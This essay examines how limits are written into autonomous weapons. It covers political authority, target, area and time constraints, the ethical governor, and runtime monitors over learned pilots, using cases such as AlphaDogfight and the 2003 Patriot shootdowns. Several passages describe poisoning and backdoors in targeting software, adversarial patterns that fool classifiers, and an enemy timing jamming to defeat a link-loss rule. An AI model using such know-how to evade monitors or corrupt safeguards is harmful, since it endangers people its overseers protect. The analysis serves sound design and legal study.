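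The authority objection applies to people as well as machines. An election or a constitution gives ministers the right to decide whether to go to war, and the public can remove them. A brilliant colonel who invades a neighbouring country on his own initiative does wrong even if the invasion goes well, and a program would also lack the authority to decide, even if it predicted the consequences better than any cabinet. Unlike the argument about right reasons, this objection cannot be outweighed by better performance. Simpson and Müller, who defend autonomous weapons, take seriously the related worry that a government that needs few soldiers may find it too easy to go to war without the consent of its people.

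One argument for handing decisions to machines is that armies already delegate routinely. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes "mission command", in which a commander states an intent, sets a threshold for risk and lets subordinates decide how to achieve the goal. A government could do the same with a machine. Ministers might approve a standing order to shoot down any drone that crosses the border, and the weapon would then be carrying out a decision they had already made.

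The reply works for orders as narrow as that one, but not for an order to strike back at the launch sites whenever the system judges it necessary. Whether force is the last resort and proportionate to the cause depends on facts at the moment of decision: what the other government intended, whether its drone had strayed, and whether talks were under way. Ministers who approved the order months earlier did not know these facts. A superior can delegate only the authority he holds, and even a minister has no authority to skip the judgement that the office exists to make.

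The objection to delegating these decisions is therefore mainly about political authority. A wider war also means more deaths, but that concern is secondary. An order not to widen the war would be useless to a weapon, because the enemy's government decides how to respond, so the limit has to specify places, targets and kinds of force, as in the table.

| Decision | Responsibility | Dignity and right reasons | Mistaken identity and people nearby | Political authority |
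| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack people within an agreed battle area | Applies, more so as the weapon becomes less predictable | Apply | Applies, most of all in towns | Already given |
| Attack a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle there | Applies | Apply, even if the weapon aims at the hull | Applies | Already given |
| Fire back at the source of an attack | Applies | Apply if a person may be there | Applies | Applies if the source is across a border |
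| Shoot down an incoming drone or missile with nobody aboard | Applies only if someone dies by mistake | Fall away | Applies | Ministers can approve it in advance |
| Destroy an uncrewed system outside the agreed area | Applies only if someone dies by mistake | Fall away | Applies | Applies |
| Strike another state or use a new kind of force | Applies | Apply if people may die | Applies | Applies, and better performance cannot outweigh it |

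## Writing the limits into the weapon

An officer who lets a weapon shoot down uncrewed aircraft on its own must express that permission as conditions a computer can check. Engineers were doing this well before modern AI. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work describes how engineers confined American weapons to a library of approved targets, a search area and a search time. A specification for a newer weapon needs those limits too, and must also cover how many weapons the system may release and of what kind, when it must hold fire, when it must ask a person, and what it does if the radio link fails.

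### Targets, area and time

Engineers can list either what the weapon may attack or what it must spare. With a list of approved targets, the software compares each object it detects with stored signatures and does nothing without a match, so an object that nobody anticipated should go unharmed. But an enemy may evade the weapon by changing a drone's shape or engine noise. With a list of things to spare, such as airliners and ambulances, disguise helps the enemy less, but any omission can kill someone. An approved list is the better default wherever there are civilians. The CAPTOR mine needed only a very short list because it listened only for submarines, and civilians have almost nothing under the sea. Weapons used in the air need a more detailed list, along with separate rules for telling enemy machines from friendly or civilian ones.

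The area can be a fixed box on the map or a zone around a target's last known position. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile used a zone. If it found no ship where it expected one, it searched everywhere the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. Such a zone grows quickly. After half an hour, a ship that can do 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles, an area of about 700 square nautical miles, and after an hour the area is four times as large. A fixed box is easier to check for fishing boats and ferries beforehand, but a moving target can leave it.

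LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon from the years after the 1991 Gulf War, could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. According to CNAS, it passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or time grew. In a hypothetical case with five civilian trucks per square mile, software that mistook one truck in a hundred for a launcher would wrongly identify about three of the 310 trucks in the search area as targets.

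For the time limit, an army can let the weapon's authority last as long as its fuel, end it at a fixed hour, or make it expire unless an operator renews it. Fuel is the loosest limit. A fixed hour lets the commander check beforehand what else will be in the area, such as a night ferry. Renewal makes a person keep reviewing whether the mission should continue, but it needs a radio link, so an enemy can end the mission by jamming the link.

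### Weapon releases and holding fire

A cap on weapon releases limits the damage even if the software gets everything else wrong, since an aircraft with four missiles can hit at most four wrong targets. The American CBU-105 bomb, which US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, scatters 40 small munitions that each pick out an armoured vehicle. That number is tolerable mainly because the munitions fall within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, on a group of vehicles that a person has chosen. But an enemy can use up a low cap with cheap decoys, so a commander who expects swarms will want a higher one, perhaps with a person reviewing the results after every few shots.

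The specification can also set the order in which the system uses its weapons. An interceptor over a town might have to try jamming before ramming, and ramming before an explosive warhead. But each attempt takes time, and a drone blinded by jamming could still crash into the town.

Conditions for holding fire take priority over the permission to attack. Some apply when the sensors detect something specific, such as a person beside the target or a civilian transponder signal. Others apply when the sensors leave doubt, such as when radar and camera disagree. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) want combat AI to signal when its confidence is low, but also to cope with overload rather than simply freeze. These demands can conflict, because if an air-defence weapon holds fire whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can win by making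 them disagree. In doubtful cases, the decision should depend on the harm a mistake could do. A weapon that might hit people should hold fire, while an interceptor over empty sea can accept weaker evidence.

### Three forms of human control

A person can approve each strike ("in the loop"), veto strikes the weapon is about to make ("on the loop"), or set bounds in advance and leave the weapon to act within them.

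| Form of control | If the operator does nothing | If the link fails | What the person can judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving each strike | No attack | No attack | This target, now |
| Holding a veto | The attack goes ahead | Nobody can stop the attack | This target, if there is time |
| Setting bounds in advance | The attack goes ahead within the bounds | The attack goes ahead within the bounds | The type of target and the place, before launch |

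Writing for CNAS, Robert Work argues for setting a weapon's limits in advance. The munitions from a CBU-105 cluster bomb strike within seconds of release, so approving each one would take 40 operators. He warns that if the Pentagon demanded live supervision of every step, commanders might go back to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. He thinks a person has exercised enough judgement by deliberately starting a lawful attack, and he points out that the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a human in or on the loop. His argument is convincing for a bomb that hits a chosen tank column within a minute, but weaker for a weapon that searches for hours, because the situation the commander judged may no longer exist.

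Hepworth and colleagues also favour bounds, because an enemy can cut the link that continuous control depends on. They mention the researcher Kate Devitt's "advanced control directives", which she modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would accept if they became unable to speak. Families and doctors often face a case that the patient never imagined, and control directives share this weakness.

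Feldman and colleagues describe how the US Navy sets limits on its Aegis air-defence system before each deployment. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and prepares packages of automatic behaviour, and the captain later decides which package to activate. This lets people deliberate ashore or on a quiet day, while the captain can still respond to what is happening.

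How useful a veto is depends on how much time the operator has. In AI dogfights in 2023, an AI-flown test jet and a piloted F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). At that speed, 2,000 feet takes 1.1 seconds. People need roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so nobody could assess the situation and veto a shot in the time left. A Shahed-type drone is much slower, and if radar detects one 20 kilometres away at 185 kilometres an hour, an operator has about six and a half minutes. That is plenty of time for one drone, but if 300 arrive together, the operator has only 1.3 seconds for each.

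Operators may also approve whatever the machine recommends. Feldman and colleagues write that regular use builds trust until people hand over responsibility and turn their attention elsewhere. They count such trust among the causes of Patriot batteries firing on friendly forces in Iraq. They give no measurements, but the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues measured reliance on automation in a 1999 experiment. Students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those without the aid caught 97 percent of the test events, while those with it caught 59 percent of the events it failed to flag. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took that action about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them showed the mistake.

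Results from students in a laboratory may not apply to trained officers, and people under stress can also ignore a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. CNAS blames the shootdown on mental overload among the commanders, who were also dealing with gunboats, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it.

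Approval therefore protects people only if operators sometimes refuse. An army that relies on it should find out how often its operators reject bad recommendations, and should ask for approval only when a person can see something the software cannot. The specification also has to set how long the weapon waits for an answer. If an attack could kill someone and no answer comes in that time, the weapon should not attack.

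### When the link fails

An armed aircraft that loses contact can return home, loiter, continue its mission or disarm. The specification needs separate rules for where the aircraft flies and whether it may still fire, because it can loiter while disarmed or fly home with permission to defend itself.

Returning to base when the link is lost saves an expensive aircraft and takes it away from civilians, but an enemy who learns the route can lie in wait. Loitering gives the link time to recover and suits brief interference, such as a hill in the way, but under steady jamming it only burns fuel. Continuing the attack defeats the jammer, which is why Ukraine lets a drone finish an attack once it has locked onto a target. However, nobody can call the attack off if a civilian car pulls up. Disarming prevents that kind of mistake, but it lets the enemy disable the weapon by jamming its link.

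Planners can test any rule for what a weapon does when it loses its data link by asking whether the enemy would rather face the weapon with the link or without it. If jamming makes the weapon less dangerous to soldiers, the enemy will jam. A rule that invites jamming can still be worth adopting where civilians are nearby. A better-protected link reduces this tradeoff, but CNAS notes that a link would have added cost and new weaknesses to LOCAAS.

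### From orders to code

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who expects machines to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, also proposed the best-known way to make them obey it. His "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast, is a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon's trigger. It permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one specific authorisation does. If *F* is the set of prohibitions and *G* the set of authorisations, the rule for a proposed attack *a* is:

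permit(*a*) if and only if *f*(*a*) is false for every *f* in *F*, and *g*(*a*) is true for at least one *g* in *G*.

The prohibitions come from the law of war and apply on every mission, while the authorisations come from the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom military units may use force. The weapon can't attack anything unless an authorisation is loaded. A new prohibition can only narrow what the weapon may do, so a lawyer can add one without working through every combination of rules. Adding an authorisation needs much more care because it can widen what the weapon may do.

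The rule is logically sound, but it depends on what the sensors can establish. For example, the program may prohibit an attack if a civilian is in the vehicle, but a camera may not show who is inside a van. If the program treats "no civilian detected" as "no civilian", the prohibition doesn't apply and the attack goes ahead. To be safe, the program has to prohibit the attack whenever it can't tell whether a civilian is inside, which puts most vans off limits. If an army finds this too strict, its sensors aren't good enough for the job.

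Engineers still have to turn written rules into functions like *f* and *g*. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) turns social, legal and ethical rules into a formal model of the states a system may be in and the moves it may make between them. A separate program runs this model alongside the system and steers the system back towards permitted states. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a similar checker for command software. Before an AI model's output becomes a command to another program, the checker blocks it if it breaks a rule, for example by lacking a required authorisation. The same paper covers contracts that specify compliance only with a stated probability, because a model with some randomness can't be guaranteed to comply on every run. Even 99.9 percent compliance per decision leaves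 a 63 percent chance of at least one breach in a thousand independent decisions, so a checker that blocks prohibited actions is the better choice for the limits that matter most.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes making orders machine-executable. A planner would write a mission plan in the usual military format and pair paragraphs of it with exact rules, each stating a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. An officer would approve the plan by signing it cryptographically, so the record shows who set its limits. A checker would then allow each proposed act, deny it, or escalate it to a named commander. For some classes of attack, several officers' checkers would all have to allow the act.

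Arkin's rule gives only yes or no, so the option of referring a case to a person is an improvement. The proposal also covers lost links, using the example of a fictional search-and-rescue drone that carries its rules on a dedicated chip. The chip blocks any manoeuvre that breaks the rules, whether or not the drone is in contact. The drone's authority lapses at preset limits, and an order to stop takes effect when the link returns. But Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper, and list a threat model and empirical tests among the work still to do. A signature proves that an officer approved a rule, but not that the code does what the officer intended or that the camera identified the target correctly.

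### "Excessive" and "hostile intent"

Some words in the law and in military orders have no obvious translation into code. Proportionality depends on whether civilian harm would be "excessive", but there is no common unit for comparing a bystander's life with the value of a bridge. The bridge's value also depends on the commander's plans and may be small once the enemy column has crossed.

A programmer can replace the legal term "excessive" with something measurable, such as "do not fire if the sensors detect anyone within 200 metres". Such a rule is usually stricter than the law, and cruder because it depends on detection. It works tolerably over open water, but over a city it would ban nearly every shot at an incoming drone, including shots that would save lives. Since civilian lives are at stake there whether or not the weapon fires, software could instead compare the expected casualties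 from debris with those expected if the drone gets through. The second estimate requires a guess about where the drone is heading.

Rules of engagement often let a force shoot first if the enemy shows "hostile intent". This is harder to write into software, which can only look for signs of intent, such as an approach at speed, an active targeting radar or radio silence. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down was flying towards the ship and didn't answer its warnings. The same signs can also mean different things from one month to the next. Feldman and colleagues point out that an exercise between allies may look like war and a cold war may look like peace.

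Enemy AI makes these signs even less reliable. Enemy engineers can plan a flight path that avoids every sign on the list, and a faulty drone can show all of them when nobody intends an attack. The weapon should act on measurable behaviour, such as crossing a line towards a defended base, and a person should make any judgement of intent. The drafters should record which word each measurement replaces and who accepted the substitution, so that nobody later treats "crossed the line" as a finding of hostility.

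### What the AI dogfights left out and put back

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated F-16 dogfights between AI programs from eight companies. The winner, from a small company named Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). It won largely by turning hard towards its opponent from the start and firing its gun head-on. In training, American pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not shoot from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which excludes head-on shots. The simulation left both rules out, and DARPA's programme manager said in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that both sides were breaking them "routinely".

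The program had no reason to keep rules that weren't part of the contest. Heron had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts towards those that score well, over at least four billion training examples. The contest did include a minimum altitude. At one stage Heron's programs dropped below it in almost half of their defensive situations, and the company focused on fixing this before the final. In the last fight the human pilot dived towards that floor, apparently hoping the AI would crash through it, but it didn't. Training can therefore instil a limit, but only if designers think of it and score it correctly. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who helped run the contest, warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that extra rewards for "good" behaviour often encourage something the designers never intended.

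Head-on gun attacks aren't unlawful in war, and the losing pilot said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take such shots at a real enemy. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* explains that the distance rule also has a combat purpose, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at close range may fly into the wreckage. That danger matters less when nobody is aboard. Before applying its pilots' rules to an uncrewed aircraft, an air force has to decide which of them protect the pilot, which protect other people, and which protect the aircraft.

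Engineers added rules that had been missing in simulation before AI fought in a real jet, the X-62A, a modified F-16. The simulated agents had not yet trained on combat training rules or weapons engagement zones, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024). They had also ignored the limits on how much stress the aircraft could withstand, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that engineers added those limits before the live flights. The X-62A also carried "safety trips", software that prevents dangerous actions such as leaving the permitted flight range or colliding. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in a DARPA video as saying that the campaign produced no violations of the training rules. Kohler's account for the Air Force adds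 that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

This is encouraging, but the campaign comprised only 21 flights, and a clean record with the trips in place doesn't show how the AI would have behaved without them. The fights were also practice, so they tested rules about flying far more than rules about whom to shoot. An armed uncrewed aircraft went further in December 2025, when an MQ-28 Ghost Bat in Australia destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. The AI on such aircraft may do much of the flying, but in that test the crew of an accompanying radar aircraft authorised the shot.

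### A monitor over a learned pilot

The safety trips are a form of independent monitor, a simple program that can overrule a complicated one. Nobody can fully explain what a large learned program will do, and the head of the Air Force's test pilot school said in DARPA's video that there was no civil or military path for certifying one for flight-critical systems. Engineers can check a small monitor much more thoroughly. The monitor also lets them change the learned program quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's safety trips with letting its team update an AI agent and fly it again within hours.

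One common method, the *control barrier function*, turns a boundary into a speed limit. Let *h* be the aircraft's distance from the edge of its permitted area. The monitor requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

which means that the aircraft may approach the edge no faster than α times its remaining distance. Suppose α is 0.1 per second and the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second. A kilometre from the edge, it may fly straight towards it. At 500 metres it may close at only 50 metres per second, so it must already be turning, and at 100 metres it must fly almost parallel to the edge. Because an aircraft can't turn instantly, the monitor also keeps calculating where a standard escape manoeuvre would lead. It steps in while that manoeuvre still ends safely.

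*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tried this on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network, with another aircraft in its path. A related monitor flew on the real jet in September 2024 and, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), met all 14 of its test points. In some of them, the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. The flights show that the monitor can restrain a determined human pilot, but not how it would handle an AI that had learned to fly right along those limits.

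Monitors are good at enforcing limits on the area, the hours, the number of weapon releases and what the aircraft does when it loses its communications link. These limits depend on position, time or a count, which an aircraft usually measures well unless someone spoofs its navigation. Monitors are much worse at enforcing the target list. If a monitor uses the same camera and recognition software as the program it checks, both will mistake the same ambulance for a target. A monitor with a different sensor helps, but an enemy can try to deceive both sensors.

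### A patrol aircraft, worked through

Suppose a coastal state wants an uncrewed aircraft to protect a port from attack drones at night. All the figures below are invented.

| Item | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Targets | Three listed types of attack drone with nobody aboard; radar and infrared must both match |
| Area | A box of sea 40 km along the coast and 25 km deep, starting 15 km offshore |
| Time | 22:00 to 01:00 |
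| Releases | Four small missiles, one per target |
| Hold fire | A vessel within 2 km of where debris would fall, a civilian transponder signal, or a target heading out to sea |
| Ask a person | For a second missile at the same target, or for any unlisted aircraft heading for the port; no answer within 20 seconds means no |
| Link loss | After 30 seconds of silence, carry on under the same limits for 10 minutes, then disarm and fly home |

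The patrol aircraft has standing permission to attack listed drones because they carry nobody and would fall into water. An unlisted aircraft might have a pilot, so attacking it requires approval, which the patrol aircraft can't get without a link. The ten minutes give the patrol aircraft time to deal with any drone that was already inside the 25-kilometre box when the link failed, since a drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour crosses the box in about eight minutes.

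An enemy can exploit that rule by starting to jam before the drones arrive. The patrol aircraft disarms ten and a half minutes after losing its link, and the drones fly 32 kilometres in that time. If jamming starts when they are that far from the box, they reach it just as the aircraft disarms. Another eight minutes of jamming gets them through, so the enemy needs less than 19 minutes in total. The enemy could learn the delay by jamming the link on two or three quiet nights and timing how long the aircraft takes to turn for home. It wouldn't have to capture the aircraft or read its code.

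Making the ten minutes longer or random would only make the enemy jam for longer. The state could keep the aircraft armed until 01:00 whatever happens to the link, but if jamming started just after 22:00, nobody could recall it for almost three hours, even if a ceasefire began or a rescue helicopter with a broken transponder flew into the box. As a compromise, the aircraft could stay armed without a link but fire only at a listed drone that it had tracked from the outer edge of the box towards the port. Guns at the port, controlled by a person, could cover the last 15 kilometres. This compromise seems acceptable here because the targets carry nobody, the debris falls in the sea and the aircraft has only four missiles. For a weapon that searches for vehicles on land, the state should accept the gap and let the weapon disarm.

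## Rules for attacking and deceiving enemy machines

The clearest official line between human and machine targets is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. An American autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive waives that review for some weapons that attack materiel targets, which means equipment rather than people. (It also waives the review for semi-autonomous weapons, because an operator selects their targets.)

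| Exempt use against materiel targets | Must an operator supervise? | Further condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defending a base with people in it, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle | Yes | "Local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks" |
| Defending a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle or vessel | Yes | The vehicle or vessel is "operationally deployed" |
| Applying non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming | No | The Pentagon's separate policy on non-lethal weapons applies |

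The directive's wording is looser for protecting drones than for protecting people. A weapon that guards a crewed ship is exempt only if it works at close range, against attacks that are urgent or arrive in large numbers. A weapon that guards an uncrewed boat doesn't have to meet either condition, so on a literal reading it could attack enemy drones long before they become an urgent threat. The difference looks deliberate, because the directive's flow chart repeats it.

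An exemption changes only who reviews the weapon. The weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and a commander must get specific approval before using it outside the exemption, for instance against people.

The exemptions also don't require the equipment to be unoccupied. A bomber is equipment, so a supervised weapon that shot down a bomber attacking a ship would arguably qualify even though it killed the crew. Canning's plan to let machines target machines had the same problem with submarines. An army that wants its rule to separate weapons that kill people from weapons that don't has to specify that the equipment has nobody aboard.

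The directive may soon change. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and by the start of December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version.

### Deciding to fire on a presumed machine

Under the law of war, a force may attack an object only if it is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite advantage at the time. An attack drone easily meets that test. A shop-bought quadcopter meets it if a soldier is using it to direct artillery, but not if a farmer is using it to inspect crops, and the two may look identical on radar. A vehicle does not become a target just because nobody is aboard. A robot that a medical unit uses only to collect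 the wounded has the same protection as an ambulance.

If the object is a military objective, the operator has to consider who might be inside or underneath it. Misjudging who is inside is the most dangerous mistake, and a Patriot crew made it in 2003 while following its rules of engagement.

In war, a force may destroy an enemy's military drone even when it is sitting idle on a runway. Whether the drone is acting in a hostile way becomes decisive when the rules of engagement allow force only in self-defence, as they often do on a tense border in peacetime, or when the operator doesn't know whose drone it is.

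The operator should also ask whether jamming or capture would be enough. The law doesn't require a force to capture equipment it could destroy. But attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, so if jamming would stop a drone just as well and with less danger to people below, they should jam it. Outside a war, force in self-defence must be necessary, which also favours the gentler measure if there is time to try it. Capture also has military value, because engineers can read the recognition code in a drone that lands intact.

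The Pentagon's exemption for non-lethal force doesn't require anyone to supervise jamming. A jammer is itself non-lethal, but a jammed drone can still fall on a crowd. An operator should therefore consider where a drone over a town will come down before jamming it.

### What hostile intent means for an AI

American rules of engagement generally treat hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force. When a fighter turns towards a ship and switches on its targeting radar, the ship's captain infers the pilot's intent. An autonomous drone has no pilot, and its course may not reflect any human decision. It might be heading for the ship because someone spoofed its navigation, or because its software generated a route its owners never considered.

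Drafters can avoid much of this difficulty by separating danger from intent. To justify stopping an incoming drone, a force needs evidence that the drone will soon do serious harm, such as its course, speed, type and distance from people. The force doesn't need to show that anyone meant the harm, just as a harbour master may stop a drifting tanker without accusing its captain. To justify force against the people who launched the drone, or to call the incident an attack by their government, a force needs evidence of what those people decided, which an interceptor's sensors can't supply.

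A danger test has its own weakness, because almost any armed drone near a base looks dangerous. The rules should say how imminent an attack must be before the operator may fire without first trying a warning, a jammer or a call to the other side. They should also exclude signs of danger that machines produce automatically. An air-defence radar may track everything that flies past, so being tracked is weak evidence that somebody is about to shoot.

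### Whether an uncrewed system may defend itself

Soldiers may shoot back because their lives are at stake. An uncrewed boat has no one aboard, so using force to defend it needs a different justification. During a war, this rarely matters when the attacker is an enemy drone, because the drone is a military objective and may be destroyed whether or not it threatens anything. Outside a war, a state can protect its equipment, but only with force that is necessary and proportionate to the loss. The Pentagon's exemption for autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles waives a review but doesn't authorise anyone to fire.

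A sensible rule would let equipment defend itself against other equipment. An uncrewed boat could shoot down a drone diving at it. It should not fire on sailors who come to tow it away, because the boat isn't worth their lives. It could instead lock its controls, wipe its memory and call for help.

The enemy would soon learn to send sailors to capture uncrewed boats. A captured boat might reveal the limits in its software, but encryption can reduce that risk, and the captain of a crewed ship nearby could decide how to respond. The rule also needs an exception for a machine whose loss would put people in immediate danger. If an uncrewed boat is the only thing protecting a crewed ship from attackers, a weapon that defends the boat is also defending the crew. The captain should decide whether the exception applies, because that depends on much more than the state of the boat.

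### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Even critics of autonomous weapons tend to accept defensive ones that hit only equipment. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, write that systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun don't raise the concerns that other autonomous weapons do. But defensive systems can still kill people. During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, which was also used to stop missiles, killed three aircrew from its own side.

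On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up a British Tornado jet. The Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen, and the ministry found that they had complied with their self-defence rules.

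A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) listed several causes of the shootdown, including the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and the wide criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles. The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the criteria covered missiles from around the world. Criteria limited to the missiles Iraq was likely to have might have excluded the Tornado. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power while appearing normal to its crew, so neither side knew anything was wrong.

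FlightGlobal also noted that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which it linked to the battery's communications equipment. The phrase seems to mean that the battery was disconnected from other units, because its crew still made the decision to launch. The Cove reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. That is much longer than an operator would have against a large drone swarm, but the crew had little to judge by except a symbol and an unanswered signal.

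On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. FlightGlobal also reported that, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16 and the F-16's pilot fired on the radar. Neither side meant to attack an ally. If software had made the decisions on both sides, and each program had treated the other's tracking as a sign of hostile intent, both might have fired within seconds.

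The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated and called the Patriot a "substantial success" overall, but concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their operators should have done more to choose targets, according to SpaceNews. This is hard to reconcile with the British account, in which people followed the procedure and fired. Both accounts can be right if the crew's approval added almost nothing to the computer's classification. The Board also found that identification systems had performed poorly, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes its remark that this was "not exactly a surprise".

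### How often "uncrewed" is wrong

Fox News, reporting on the Board's findings, wrote that Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Counting the two aircraft, that makes eleven objects destroyed, two of them with people aboard. The proportion was so high partly because there were many coalition aircraft in the sky and few Iraqi missiles. Likewise, if a weapon may attack only uncrewed aircraft, crewed aircraft hit by mistake will make up a larger share of those it destroys when most aircraft in the area are crewed.

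In a hypothetical case, radar detects 10,000 aircraft, 1 percent of them crewed. The software wrongly labels 2 percent of the crewed aircraft as uncrewed and correctly labels 95 percent of the drones.

- There are 100 crewed aircraft, and the software labels 2 of them uncrewed.
- There are 9,900 drones, and the software labels 9,405 of them uncrewed.
- Of the 9,407 aircraft labelled uncrewed, 2 have people aboard, or about 1 in 4,700.

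The table repeats the sum with other invented inputs.

| Share of aircraft with people aboard | Crewed aircraft labelled uncrewed | Chance that an aircraft labelled uncrewed has people aboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 1% | 20% | 1 in 470 |
| 30% | 2% | 1 in 112 |
| 30% | 20% | 1 in 12 |

When the share of crewed aircraft rises from 1 percent to 30 percent, the label is about 42 times more likely to be wrong, even though the software hasn't changed. To bring the error rate back to 1 in 4,700, the software could mislabel only about one crewed aircraft in 2,100, instead of one in 50. A weapon that is safe enough over a front line full of drones may therefore be unsafe near an airbase. The permission to fire should depend on how many crewed aircraft are likely to be nearby, and it should lapse when a friendly squadron takes off.

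The figure of 1 in 4,700 also describes the risk only from the operator's side. A crew that flies past the weapon has a 2 percent chance of being labelled uncrewed, however many drones are in the sky. If each flight carried that risk independently, a crew that made 50 flights would have a 64 percent chance of at least one wrong label. In practice the errors would probably cluster, because an aircraft with broken identification equipment has the same fault at every battery it passes.

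A stricter threshold for labelling aircraft uncrewed would protect more crews but let more drones through, and commanders are under pressure to avoid that. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. An earlier memo, from September, left the existing rules on operational use unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It is reasonable to record the harm from not firing, since drones kill people too. But an army that records only that harm will set the threshold too low, so it should also record every crewed aircraft that its software labels uncrewed, even if nobody fires at it.

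### Deceiving a sensor

The Tornado deceived the Patriot by accident, but an enemy will try to deceive such systems on purpose, and much of that deception is legal. The law has always allowed ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio traffic. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024, International Review of the Red Cross) treats most anti-AI countermeasures as ruses too.

Deception can now be invisible to people. Kwik recounts an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern designed to fool image-recognition software. Anyone could see that it was a turtle, but Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90 percent certainty, even when the researchers turned it around. An army could use such a pattern without any access to the enemy's software. With access to the training data, it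 could also *poison* the software, for example so that the weapon learns to ignore anyone in sunglasses. A *backdoor* is a hidden flaw of this kind that has no effect until the attacker shows the weapon a chosen trigger.

Deception becomes unlawful when it abuses the protection the law gives to certain people and things. Article 37 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions bans *perfidy*, which means killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by making him believe that the law protects someone or something, while intending to betray that belief. A standard example is attacking while falsely displaying a red cross. The United States and Israel, which haven't joined the protocol, dispute how much harm a deception must cause to violate the ban.

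The word "believe" is hard to apply when the adversary is a machine. Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a hypothetical convoy that transmits humanitarian codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The defenders' AI classifies it as medical and a second system holds fire, without any person looking at the convoy and believing it is medical. The convoy, which has nobody aboard, then launches drones that kill the defenders.

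In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that this wasn't perfidy, because the ban refers to a human adversary and a machine only executes its program. He thought the case for perfidy would be easier to make if a human operator had cancelled the strike. In a 2026 article, Kwik, Samuel White and Dora Velenczei take the opposite view. Their test is whether the false signal caused the weapon to act as the law requires, whatever happened inside it. Otherwise, an army that designed its weapons to spare ambulances would be easier to attack than one that didn't, and armies would have a reason to stop doing so.

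The later view is more convincing, and there is a simpler argument for it. The officers who wrote the rule "hold fire on medical vehicles" believed that the signal was trustworthy, and the attacker betrayed that belief. The attacker therefore deceived people, even though their belief was general and formed before the attack. A court that reads "lead him to believe" strictly might still disagree, and the 2026 article doesn't cite a case that has settled the question.

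| Deception | Likely legal status |
| --- | --- |
| A decoy that draws an interceptor's fire | Lawful ruse |
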